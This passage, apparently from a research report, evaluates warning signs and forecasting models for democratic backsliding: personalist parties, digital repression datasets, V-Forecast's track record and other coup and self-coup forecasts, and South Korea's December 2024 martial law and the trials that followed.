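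Colleagues in a personalist party often owe their jobs to the leader. Many are relatives or loyalists with little experience of government who could not expect to win office without the leader's name. Even those who object would find it hard to act together. Members of a new party may have nothing in common except the leader, and they lack an old party's years of bargaining with one another. *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* applies the same reasoning to the civil service, which personalist parties are less likely to protect from political interference.

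Voters are less likely to notice that anything is wrong when a leader's own party doesn't object. Frantz argues that most people have no time to study constitutional law and rely on politicians they trust to tell them when a leader has gone too far. Conservative politicians in Britain turned against Boris Johnson, and some members of President Yoon's party opposed martial law in South Korea. But when a whole party praises a purge of the courts, its supporters hear that the purge is saving democracy.

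Klašnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) offer a different explanation, in which the party gives way because the leader is charismatic and wins votes. Punishing the leader would hurt the party too much, even if its senior members have careers and connections of their own. On this account, an old party can become personalist too.

The difference matters for the United States. Trump did not found the Republican Party, so a forecaster who looked only at party creation would have missed him, although his lack of party experience would have raised his score on the full index. Klašnja and colleagues' theory fits his case better, and it suggests tracking how much a party depends on its leader for votes. Unlike who founded the party, that dependence can change while the leader is in office.

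Hungary offers mixed support for treating party creation as a warning sign. Orbán helped found Fidesz in 1988, became prime minister in 1998, and left office after losing the 2002 election. In opposition, he changed the party's rules to gain control over the choice of its local leaders and all its parliamentary candidates, as CNAS describes. A warning based on party creation would have been a false alarm in 1998 but correct in 2010. Forecasters who tracked control over nominations would have seen what had changed.

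### Value in a forecast

| Warning sign | Source of the coding | Decline with the sign | Decline without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist leader | Academic writing, whenever published | 24% of leaders | 6% of leaders |
| Anti-pluralist governing party | Experts' later ratings of conduct before the election | 29% of democracies, in the following year | 4% of democracies, in the following year |
| Leader created the party | Public record from before the leader took office | 8.9% of leaders | 2.9% of leaders |

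The percentages cannot be ranked because each study defines decline differently. Party creation has the smallest ratio, about three to one. Hindsight could have inflated the other two ratios, but the different definitions could also explain the gap. Party creation is still the safest of the three to use in a test forecast because anyone could have recorded it on election day.

Used alone, this warning sign would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 400 elected leaders had created their own parties. At the rates in the table, about 9 of those 100 would preside over a steep decline, as would about 9 of the other 300. Flagging all the founders would catch half the declines but would also raise 91 false alarms, for an AUC-ROC of about 0.63.

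Personalism also overlaps with the earlier EDI scores that a forecaster always has, so its value for forecasting depends on how much it adds to them. In a model that compared each country only with itself, a one-standard-deviation rise in personalism was associated with an EDI 0.029 lower. When Frantz and colleagues added the EDI for the two previous years, the estimate shrank to 0.007, less than the yearly fall of 0.01 that can open an ERT episode. They warn that the smaller estimate may be biased, and other methods gave larger ones.

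Personalism does seem to help predict democratic collapse beyond what populism predicts. The two traits often occur together when a leader first wins office, but in a model that included populism, each standard deviation of personalism still raised the yearly risk of collapse by about one percentage point. Personalism may add less once the model includes polarization, which *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) found tends to rise after personalist parties take power. Measuring polarization before the election avoids that overlap. The paper found no corresponding effect on citizens' support for democracy, so opinion polls on that question may give no warning.

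Personalism is probably most useful as a warning sign when combined with the governing party's share of seats. A loyal party needs more than a third of the seats to rewrite the constitution, but two-thirds is often enough, and Friesen and Riedl found that judges rarely resist a party that strong. A forecaster could record both as soon as the votes are counted, then test on later elections whether the combination predicts declines better than either does alone.

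## Digital repression data as a predictor

The size and loyalty of a governing party suggest how easily a leader could change the rules, but they don't show whether the government spies on its critics online or cuts off their internet access. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) defines digital repression as the use of new technologies, mainly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control. Digital repression might give early warning because a government can start it quickly and with far fewer people than the East German Stasi, which had about one spy for every 66 citizens.

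### What the datasets measure

The broadest source is the Digital Society Project (DSP), which uses V-Dem's network of experts. V-Dem's *Digital Society Project* page describes 35 indicators covering virtually all countries since 2000. The current data run to 2025. Four of the questions in the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) are especially relevant to power grabs:

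- how often the government blocks political content online;
- how often it shuts down the internet;
- how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media;
- how often it uses social media to mislead its own population.

Experts answer each question on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the least repression, except on questions about what a government could do, whether or not it does it, where a high score means more capacity. Averaging the two kinds of score without reversing one will partly cancel them out. Mechkova and colleagues also advise against using any score based on three or fewer experts, a problem mainly in small countries.

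The data start in 2000, but the questions first appeared in V-Dem's ninth release, in 2019. Experts therefore rated the first 19 years in retrospect, with the same risk of hindsight bias as in V-Dem's party ratings.

Freedom House publishes a separate yearly report, Freedom on the Net, which began with a pilot edition in 2009. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) assessed 72 countries and found that conditions worsened in 27 and improved in 17. The next edition (Freedom House, 2026) covers only 38 because the organization paused its work on the other 34. It had already ended longstanding contracts with researchers after losing government funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. Some changes in the scores may therefore come from a change of researchers.

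Access Now, a digital rights group, has documented individual internet shutdowns since 2017, using news articles, government orders, traffic measurements and first-hand accounts. It warns that it may miss some shutdowns and that its totals change as new information arrives. Such a record can capture events that barely affect a yearly rating. In June 2024, Kenya's government responded to tax protests by cutting connectivity for about seven hours and arresting hundreds of people. Freedom House recorded this as the year's worst decline, but a single short shutdown falls between the top two answers on the DSP scale, "never, or almost never" and "a few occasions".

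*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, by the political scientist Steven Feldstein (2025), provides one index of digital repression and another of the capacity for it. His separate index of AI surveillance, first published in 2019, records which governments have acquired tools such as facial recognition. The DSP has no question specifically about AI surveillance, so a forecaster who wants to test it as a predictor needs a source like Feldstein's.

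| Dataset | What it records | Coverage | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Society Project | Expert ratings on 35 indicators | Virtually all countries | 2000–2025 |
| Freedom on the Net | Internet freedom scores | 72 countries in 2025, 38 in 2026 | From 2009 |
| Access Now | Individual shutdowns | Worldwide | Project launched in 2017 |
| Feldstein's Digital Repression Index | Repression and capacity | Worldwide | 2005–2024 |
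| Feldstein's AI surveillance index | Governments' acquisition of AI surveillance tools | Worldwide | First published in 2019 |

### Does digital repression keep autocrats in power?

Frantz and colleagues used six DSP items to measure digital repression and four to measure the capacity for it, then studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. When a dictatorship's repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of an anti-government protest the following year was 4 to 6 percentage points lower. The average chance was 58 percent.

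The evidence on survival is weaker. Forty-one of the dictatorships collapsed, a rate of 3.8 percent a year. In comparisons between regimes, a one-point higher repression score was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third from the base rate. But this result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime only with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. Regimes that repress heavily online may last longer for other reasons, such as a loyal army.

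Research has found that digital repression tends to rise with torture and political killings. In Egypt, the government hacked dissidents' phones and used what it learned to decide whom to arrest. Because of this overlap with older forms of repression that V-Dem already measures, data on digital repression can add only limited new information to a model.

Cambodia is their main example of digital repression reducing protest. After a fraudulent election in July 2013 brought thousands onto the streets, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" in late 2014 and passed a restrictive telecommunications law in 2015. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. However, the government also used force, and the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the cyber unit existed. V-Dem's 2026 list dates Cambodia's current decline from 2016, so the digital repression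 did come first. But the government had been in power since 1979, so a forecaster in 2015 would have seen an established autocracy becoming harsher rather than a democracy in danger.

These findings concern how long dictatorships last, not whether elected leaders become dictators. They may be more relevant to whether a power grab succeeds once it has begun. Popular resistance stopped most of the failed term-limit evasions that Versteeg and colleagues recorded, so a government that can prevent protests may be more likely to succeed.

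There is less evidence on democracies. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression rose in both democracies and dictatorships, but that democracies used less of it than their capacity would suggest. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that uses DSP data, argues that elected governments have adopted similar practices under certain conditions. No published study seems to have tested whether these data improve forecasts of autocratization in democracies.

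### What digital data added to forecasts of electoral violence

The closest test comes from Randahl, Leis and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Electoral Violence*. They forecast whether a national election would have no violence, moderate violence or severe violence, counting government intimidation as violence. They built 33 models from different groups of predictors, including several based on the DSP. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They combined the best models into a weighted average, which correctly predicted the level of violence one year ahead for 417 of 502 country-years with elections between 2014 and 2023.

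Two of the 33 models can be compared directly, as one uses V-Dem indices and basic economic and population data, and the other adds a "digital infrastructure" group. Randahl, Leis and Gåsste (2025) repeated the exercise for 2011 to 2024 in *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025*. The table gives the scores without and with the added group. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.

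| Test | Brier score | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, one year ahead | 0.131 → 0.129 | 0.909 → 0.914 | 0.805 → 0.815 |
| 2024 paper, two years ahead | 0.134 → 0.132 | 0.903 → 0.905 | 0.804 → 0.813 |
| 2025 report, one year ahead | 0.130 → 0.129 | 0.928 → 0.931 | 0.822 → 0.823 |
| 2025 report, two years ahead | 0.135 → 0.132 | 0.922 → 0.923 | 0.812 → 0.816 |

Every score in the table improved, but only slightly. In the 2024 paper, adding the group produced about four more correct forecasts one year ahead but about four fewer two years ahead. The four rows share many elections, so they are not independent confirmations. The small gain may not come from digital data, because the added group also includes ratings of print and broadcast media and of the election authority's independence.

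In the 2024 paper's combined forecast, models based mainly on DSP data received about 8 percent of the weight, but the researchers had chosen the weights using the same years they tested the forecast on. The 2025 report fixed this by setting each year's weights from earlier years only. The DSP models then averaged about 5 percent of the weight in one-year forecasts and 8 percent in two-year forecasts. Their share was unstable, at zero in the one-year forecast for 2025 and 12 percent in the two-year forecast for 2026.

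A model limited to online monitoring, censorship and arrests got no weight in any year, although on its own it had an AUC-ROC of 0.89 for forecasts one year ahead. Its predictors may still have been useful, since larger models contained them too. Adding predictors could also make forecasts worse. In the 2024 paper, the model with every available feature had a Brier score of 0.166, much worse than the 0.131 of the model with only V-Dem indices and basic national data.

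These results may not carry over to power grabs. More than half of the elections in the data had some violence or intimidation, whereas autocratization begins in only about 3 percent of democracies a year. Past electoral violence also predicts future electoral violence very well, and forecasts of autocratization onset have no equally strong predictor.

### Why power grabs are harder to forecast with these data

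A government's capacity for digital repression is a poor guide to how much it uses that capacity. Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more than their capacity scores suggest, because shutting down the internet takes little skill. Many democracies repress less than their scores suggest. The capacity index also includes cyber security, which any government needs against hackers. Feldstein's AI surveillance index has a similar limitation, since a city may buy facial recognition to catch thieves.

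Capacity for digital repression could still matter in combination with other warning signs. An elected leader inherits whatever surveillance tools earlier governments bought, and these may be more dangerous when the leader has a personalist party and two-thirds of the seats. But so few leaders fit that description that the combined effect would be very hard to estimate from the data.

Actual repression is more informative, but it may already be part of the takeover. Media censorship has increased in most of the countries that V-Dem lists as autocratizing, so online censorship has probably increased in many of them too. Repression can still help a forecaster if it appears before the other signs, but some of these measures change late. Georgia fell from Free to Partly Free only in Freedom House's 2026 edition, nine years after V-Dem now says its decline began. The United States is still rated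 Free, although V-Dem dates its decline from 2024. The underlying scores are a better choice than these broad categories. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the US score has fallen substantially over the years.

Yearly ratings can also make an effect look like a cause. In Tunisia, experts recorded a large drop in digital repression in 2011 because protesters had overthrown President Ben Ali that year. Frantz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous year's rating. A one-year lag may be too short for power grabs, because V-Dem's onset dates can be later than the first attacks on courts or parliament.

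The short history of the data is the hardest problem to fix. Democracies see about two onsets of decline a year, so the DSP period contains roughly 50, and fewer once a forecaster removes those that the executive did not cause. A model trained on data up to 2014 would have about 30 onsets to learn from, fewer than the number of DSP indicators. Freedom House's scores cover even fewer onsets. Even if all 38 countries in the 2026 edition were democracies with no decline under way, a forecaster would expect only about one a year to start declining.

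### A fair test

The best test would compare two versions of the same model, one with the digital items and one without:

1. Use the onset label for declines led by the executive, and give both versions the same democracies and years.
2. Include the existing democracy score, checks by courts and parliament, polarization, the governing party's seats, offline censorship and repression of civil society in both versions. Otherwise the digital items will get credit for information that older measures already contain.
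3. Add only two digital predictors, one for repression and one for capacity, and choose how to calculate them before looking at the results.
4. For each test year from about 2015 to 2023, train both versions only on earlier years, without the latest provisional labels.
5. Compare the Brier scores, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole countries, not single years.
6. Repeat the test with digital ratings from three years before the forecast. If the improvement disappears, the items are probably detecting takeovers already under way.

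This test could detect only a large improvement. Suppose the test years contain 20 onsets and 600 country-years without one, and the basic model has an AUC-ROC of 0.75. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.9, the digital items would have to raise the AUC-ROC by almost 0.06 for the difference to be statistically significant. The largest gain in the electoral violence tests was 0.005.

Forecasting the size of the change in each country's democracy score would make better use of the data, because every country-year would contribute, not just the few with an onset. But a model could do well by predicting small movements in stable countries, so this test should only supplement the onset test.

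Hindsight may have influenced the ratings, which requires a separate check. The Digital Society Project (DSP) items first appeared in 2019, so a researcher can use the original releases only for forecasts made from that year on. Those forecasts cover about ten onsets through 2023, too few to settle the question. Publishing forecasts from both versions each spring would prevent hindsight from affecting future tests, but collecting 20 more onsets would take about a decade.

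## Forecasting models and their track records

Several groups have published forecasts of political upheaval, so some of their predictions can be compared with what happened. Most of their models forecast how leaders lose power, and only a few cover what leaders do to keep it.

### Coups and irregular changes of leader

The Political Instability Task Force, a research program funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, produced one of the best-known models in 2010. It used four variables, and the main one identified partial democracies with factional politics. The model forecast political instability in general, including adverse changes of leadership. An abrupt self-coup might count, but an alert could equally mean some other upheaval, and the model would probably miss a slow legal takeover.

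The task force also sponsored a project at Duke University. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts cases in which a leader enters or leaves office outside the country's rules and conventions. It counts 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, including coups, rebellions and resignations forced by protest. A leader who breaks the rules and stays in office doesn't count. Niger therefore appears in the data for February 2010, when soldiers removed President Mamadou Tandja, but not for his self-coup in 2009. Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast refused to leave office after losing the 2010 election, but the recorded event is his removal the following April.

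The Duke forecast combined seven smaller models, each of which estimated separately whether a country was at risk at all and, if so, when a change was likely. In months held back from training, the combined model had an AUC-ROC of 0.84, although those months contained only eight events. At the researchers' preferred cutoff, it caught about a quarter of events, and about half of its alarms came within six months of an event.

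The live forecast for April to September 2014, which used data up to March, succeeded in Thailand, where the army seized power on May 22. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a blog post by the forecasters, ranked Thailand fourth. A later version of the Duke report ranked it fifth, with a probability of 6 percent. In the post's comments, Beger defended an earlier estimate of 9 percent as 50 times the base rate, but this compares a six-month probability with a monthly rate. The six-month base rate was about 1 percent, so the estimate was about nine times as high.

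One success is also weak evidence by itself. The probabilities for the top 20 countries in the later version add up to about 1.2, so the model predicted roughly one event among them. Turkey ranked eighth, with a 4 percent chance of an irregular change of leader. Marshall and Marshall record an auto-coup there in 2014, but a leader's own power grab counts as a non-event in the Duke target.

Two other systems forecast only coups. CoupCast began at the nonprofit One Earth Future and provided monthly updates. According to the project's page, its published estimates run to August 2021. Jonathan Powell now directs it from the University of Kentucky, and his team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

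Predictive Heuristics, the forecasting group that Beger works with, published coup forecasts for 2020 based on Powell and Thyne's list. In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, which included 18 country-years with a coup attempt, its model had an AUC-ROC of 0.81, which seems close to the best scores in this field, and an AUC-PR of only 0.047, about four times the base rate. The model would not have forecast a self-coup, because Powell and Thyne's list excludes them.

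### How V-Forecast works

V-Dem's own forecasting project, V-Forecast, is closer to the subject because the events it forecasts include power grabs by sitting leaders. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn 2019) introduced the project when no public system forecast adverse regime transitions (ARTs), which are drops in a country's regime class. V-Forecast estimates each country's chance of an ART within the next two years.

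The forecast target mixes power grabs with coups and other events. V-Dem (2019) gives three examples: the 2014 coup in Thailand, the Bangladeshi government's violent response to protests in 2012, and Viktor Orbán's gradual attacks on the courts and media in Hungary.

The models draw on more than 400 variables, according to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*. Besides V-Dem's own indicators, these cover income, population, ethnic groups' access to power, past coups and armed conflict. The data include more than 7,000 country-years since 1970, and the predictors always come from the year before the two-year window. With so many variables and so few events, a model can easily find patterns that are only coincidences. V-Dem uses three methods that limit this problem in different ways:

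- Logistic regression with elastic-net regularization shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, often to zero.
- A random forest, the method behind the electoral violence forecasts, averages out the errors of single decision trees.
- A gradient boosted forest builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

The published risk is the simple average of the three methods' estimates. Averaging reduces the effect of each method's quirks, but V-Dem warns that models this complex make it hard to tell which variables drive a prediction.

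V-Dem tested the system by imitating live use. It trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009 and used data from 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012. It then added a year to the training data and forecast 2012 and 2013, and so on. This method is much better than a random split, but every test used version 12 of V-Dem's data, published in 2022, so even the first forecast relied on revised scores.

### What the scores mean

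In these tests the averaged model had an AUC-PR of 0.45 and an AUC-ROC of 0.85. V-Dem compares this with a naive forecast that gives every country the base rate of about 4 percent, which would score 0.04 and 0.50.

Suppose seven of the 169 countries, or about four percent, drop a class, and the model had ranked them 1st, 3rd, 5th, 9th, 20th, 50th and 110th. The AUC-PR is then (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 4/9 + 5/20 + 6/50 + 7/110) / 7, or 0.45. The model would order 964 of the 1,134 pairs of countries correctly, for an AUC-ROC of 0.85. Other rankings can produce the same two scores, but this one gives a fair idea of the model's quality. A diplomat who watched the top ten countries would be watching four of the seven that dropped and six that did not. To catch all seven, the diplomat would have to watch 110 countries, almost two-thirds of the total.

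The 4 percent benchmark may be too low. V-Dem describes it as the chance over two years, but it looks more like a yearly rate. Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022), in *Data for Democracy*, used much the same target and counted 335 drops and nearly 7,700 country-years without one, a yearly rate of 4.2 percent. Over 2017 and 2018, 14 countries, or 8.3 percent, had an ART. If about 8 percent is typical of a two-year window, a naive forecast would have an AUC-PR of 0.08. V-Forecast's score would still be five or six times that, instead of eleven times the naive score.

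### Checking the 2019 list

One of the two ten-country lists in V-Dem's 2019 report was a test forecast for 2017 and 2018. Five of the listed countries had an adverse regime transition (ART) in those years, as did nine countries not on the list. In V-Dem's simulations, the most likely number of listed countries to have an ART was three, and the chance of five or more was 14 percent. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) was 0.37 for those two years, lower than the average over all years.

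The other list was a live forecast for 2019 and 2020. V-Dem gave a 75 percent chance that at least two of the ten countries would fall to a lower regime class. All ten were electoral democracies in the 2019 report, which covers 2018. The table shows how V-Dem (2020) and V-Dem (2021) classified them for 2019 and 2020.

| Rank | Country | Class in 2019 | Class in 2020 | Lower than in 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
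| 1 | Philippines | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| 2 | Fiji | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| 3 | Mali | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| 4 | Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| 5 | Guatemala | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | No |
| 6 | Kosovo | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | No |
| 7 | Kyrgyzstan | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
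| 8 | Moldova | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | No |
| 9 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | No |
| 10 | Tanzania | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Yes |

Six of the ten, including the top four, were in a lower class. This suggests that V-Dem's probabilities for the riskiest countries were too low, as they had been for 2017 and 2018. However, some of the six may not have changed class during the forecast period, because each report uses a new release of the data, which also revises past years. If the newer releases put Kyrgyzstan, for example, below the line for democracy in 2018 as well, it had no ART in 2019 or 2020 and should not count as a correct forecast. A proper score would take every year from a single later release.

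V-Dem's 2019 report classed 99 countries as democracies, and 15 of them appeared as autocracies in at least one of the next two reports. V-Dem's list included six of the 15 but left out Albania, Benin, Bolivia, Burkina Faso, India, Ivory Coast, Malawi, Niger and Nigeria. Five of those nine were autocracies in the 2020 report but democracies again in the 2021 report, so they may just have been close to the threshold between the two categories. Albania is the extreme case, appearing as a liberal democracy, an electoral autocracy and an electoral democracy in three successive reports.

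Only eight of the 99 countries were autocracies in both later reports, and the list included six of them, missing Bolivia and Benin. Benin is the more serious miss because it fell from liberal democracy to electoral autocracy in a single year. V-Dem describes a 2018 penal code that penalized opposition parties and civil society organizations, followed by electoral laws that made running for parliament prohibitively expensive. These changes resemble the legal takeovers that forecasters most want to catch early.

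### A simple rule that does almost as well

Anyone reading the 2019 report could have made a similar list without machine learning. V-Dem puts a minus sign beside a country's class when measurement error means it might belong in the class below. Twelve electoral democracies had that mark for 2018, including all ten countries on the list. The other two, Gambia and Seychelles, were still democracies in both later reports. Flagging all twelve would have caught the same six countries with two more false alarms.

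This one forecast window shows that a forecast with the same risk for every country is too easy a benchmark. A model should also have to beat a simple rule based only on a country's current class and its distance from the threshold for the class below. One window is not enough to show that the simple rule is as good as the model in general.

Warode and colleagues' results suggest why that distance matters so much. They trained two models on more than 430 indicators and tested them on data from 2016 to 2020. In one of the models, the three most important indicators were whether officials are elected, how independent the election authority is, and whether lower-house elections take place without interruption. The RoW classes are based largely on elections, so these indicators partly measure how near a country already is to the line. The two models performed about equally well in validation,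 but one was significantly better in the final test, so validation scores did not reliably indicate which would forecast better.

A country close to losing its status as a democracy may also be well past the start of a takeover. Hungary was a correct forecast, but Orbán had won his two-thirds majority nine years before the 2019 report. Mali's 2020 military coup came after V-Dem had classed the country as an autocracy. V-Forecast's record therefore supports using it to predict which weak democracies will soon lose that status. The record is much weaker evidence that the model can detect a leader who has just begun to dismantle a strong democracy, and the miss in Benin is a bad sign.

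### Have the forecasts continued?

V-Dem does not seem to have published new ART forecasts since those for 2022 and 2023. Its public page still shows those estimates, which are based on version 12 of the data, while the current dataset is version 16. V-Dem's *The V-Forecast Project*, a description on the University of Gothenburg's website, still presents the forecasts for 2019 and 2020. The outcomes for 2022 and 2023 have been known since early 2024, so a researcher could use them for a second live test, ideally comparing the forecasts with the simple rule as well.

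### The Democratic Space Barometer

The second tool described in V-Dem's *V-Forecast* overview is the Democratic Space Barometer, which forecasts changes in parts of a democracy instead of its regime class. It covers six dimensions:

- associational;
- economic;
- electoral;
- governing;
- individual;
- informational.

The International Republican Institute, a US organization that promotes democracy abroad, developed the dimensions in 2016 through workshops with donors and aid groups. It chose areas where outside assistance could help. Each dimension has its own V-Dem index. A "closing event" is a one-year fall in that index that reaches a set threshold, and an "opening event" is a one-year rise that does. Each dimension has its own threshold because some indices normally move more than others.

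The system has 12 random forest models, presumably one for openings and one for closings in each dimension. They use data on 169 countries from 1970 to 2019 to estimate the chance of at least one such event in 2020 or 2021.

This design avoids some of the problems with ARTs. A strong democracy can have a closing event without coming close to autocracy. The forecast also shows which part of the system is in danger, which is useful because a threat to the media calls for a different response from a threat to elections. Judging by its name, the governing dimension is the closest to executive aggrandizement. But because a closing event requires a large change within one year, this approach can miss slow takeovers. A government that weakens parliament a little every year could stay below the threshold throughout, whereas the ERT rules would add up the small declines. Like ARTs, closing events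 don't distinguish between a president's actions and a coup.

The barometer's forecasts end in 2021, so it can serve as a design for a new system but does not provide current warnings.

### A separate forecast for self-coups

*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, Djuve's 2025 conference paper, treats self-coups as a separate outcome. It gives monthly forecasts for regime breakdown of any kind and for each of four types: coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization guided by the incumbent. The models are trained on the more than 2,000 regime changes in the Historical Regimes Data.

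Djuve's baseline model uses the short list of predictors from her earlier work with Knutsen and Wig, including income, growth and the level of democracy. She then trains models on other themes with the same machine-learning methods and compares their performance with the baseline. This design is useful because it can show whether a new group of variables improves forecasts of self-coups or only those of coups. Finally, she combines models to produce live forecasts for every country over the next three years.

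Djuve's abstract describes the models as "high-performing" but includes no scores, and neither the full paper nor any test results seem to be public. Goldsmith's list has about two self-coups a year worldwide, or roughly one for every 1,000 country-months, so a naive monthly forecast would have an AUC-PR of about 0.001. A self-coup model that scored 0.02 would be far below V-Forecast's 0.45 but still 20 times the chance level. The score for breakdowns of any kind could also be high even if the model were poor at predicting self-coups, because coups and uprisings are more common and therefore easier to learn from.

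The Historical Regimes Data also limit what the model can forecast. They record only substantial changes to a regime's rules, so they can miss slow takeovers, and a failed self-coup, such as Jorge Serrano's in Guatemala in 1993, probably counts as a non-event. The fourth type covers only liberalization, so the model seems to have no separate forecast for changes that an incumbent guides toward autocracy without a self-coup. Still, the model is the only one of these systems designed to give a separate probability that a sitting leader will carry out a self-coup.

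### Live forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Machine Learning for Peace, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, used software to classify news articles and make monthly forecasts of changes in civic space, meaning people's freedom to organize, speak and influence politics. The forecasts recently lost their funding. *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries* (Moratz, Springman and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's data, which track 20 kinds of event in 65 developing countries from 2012 to 2024. The researchers collected more than 120 million articles, over 95 percent of them from outlets in those countries.

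DevLab's *Forecasts* reports that funding for forecasting ended in February 2025, when the Trump administration canceled a Defense Department research program and dismantled the US Agency for International Development. The last forecast dates from November 2024, as does the final update described in Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*.

News data like these can show a change within weeks, so they could reduce the long delay in V-Dem's yearly scores. But the project measures how much attention the media give to each kind of event. If a leader takes over the main newspapers, reports of arrests and censorship may fall just as arrests and censorship increase. A forecaster would have to watch for a sudden drop in such reports as well as a rise.

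Forecasting tournaments ask people to estimate the probability of specific events. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025) asked about the six months starting in April 2025. The 95 participants made 838 forecasts, and their final combined probability was 28 percent. In October an elite military unit seized power in Madagascar, and the question resolved as "yes". A single question can't show whether 28 percent was a poor estimate. It also can't show how well people forecast self-coups, because it used Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which excludes them.

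The tournament most relevant to executive aggrandizement, the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, covers only the United States. It comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have monitored democratic norms since 2017. Bright Line Watch chose 39 indicators in six areas, including the rule of law, checks and balances, and electoral integrity. For each question, forecasters predict whether a specific, observable event will happen within a two-year period. Metaculus added a $10,000 prize pool to encourage accurate forecasts.

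This format avoids several problems with forecasts of V-Dem scores. Forecasters know in advance what would count as a "yes", nobody has to wait years for a decline to reach a threshold, and later revisions to an index can't change the answer. Questions can also cover a single step, such as a refusal to act on contempt referrals, well before the country's overall score changes.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a commentary on the project, raises two objections. The first is that a prediction market would be harder to manipulate, because bettors could profit by correcting a distorted price. The second is that Bright Line Watch, which may not really be nonpartisan, chooses the questions in the index. That choice could bias the overall index, for instance by leaving out abuses that one party is more likely to commit. It doesn't affect the probability for any single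 question, so a forecaster can use the individual estimates and ignore the total.

The base rates are a bigger difficulty. Metaculus filled in the answers for 2021 to 2024, which gives only two earlier periods for each question. Joe Biden was president for all but the first 20 days of that time, so the record is weak evidence of how often these events happen under a president who wants to escape checks on the office. Forecasters have to rely on other countries, earlier US history or their own judgment of the president. Applying the same 39 questions to past governments in countries such as Hungary, Poland and Brazil would give them a better starting point, although the questions would need adapting to each country's institutions.

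## South Korea's martial law declaration of December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television late on December 3, 2024, a few weeks after Machine Learning for Peace issued its last forecast. His attempt to shut down the National Assembly lasted about six hours. The trials that followed produced a detailed record of his preparations, which researchers can compare with what forecasters could have known.

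### The night and the trials

Yoon spoke at about 10:30 p.m. and said he wanted to eradicate "anti-state forces". He accused the liberal opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralyzing the government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget. His decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

*"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*, The Asia Business Daily's summary of the later insurrection judgment, describes the military's orders. Special forces were to clear the Assembly building and keep lawmakers out. Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun read the head of military counterintelligence a list of 14 people to arrest. The arrest teams were to start with opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, and the Assembly's speaker. Other troops went to the National Election Commission to seize its servers,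 on the pretext of investigating election fraud.

The soldiers were slow to reach the Assembly, according to the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025). Lee livestreamed his journey there and called on citizens to defend the building. The crowd kept soldiers out of the main hall. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 lawmakers, including some from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

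The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on April 4, 2025, and Lee won the early presidential election that June.

On February 19, 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the crime was mainly sending troops to paralyze the Assembly, not declaring martial law. Prosecutors are asking the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

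Three other cases grew out of the declaration. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) covers the first to reach the Supreme Court. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term* (2026) describes the most recent ruling, and *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the only acquittal.

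| Case | Latest ruling | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal decision due January 26, 2027 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years, cut from 30, December 4, 2026 | Decided on appeal |
| Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, July 2026 | Final |
| Perjury at the former prime minister's trial | Acquittal, November 2026 | Final |

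### What forecasters had

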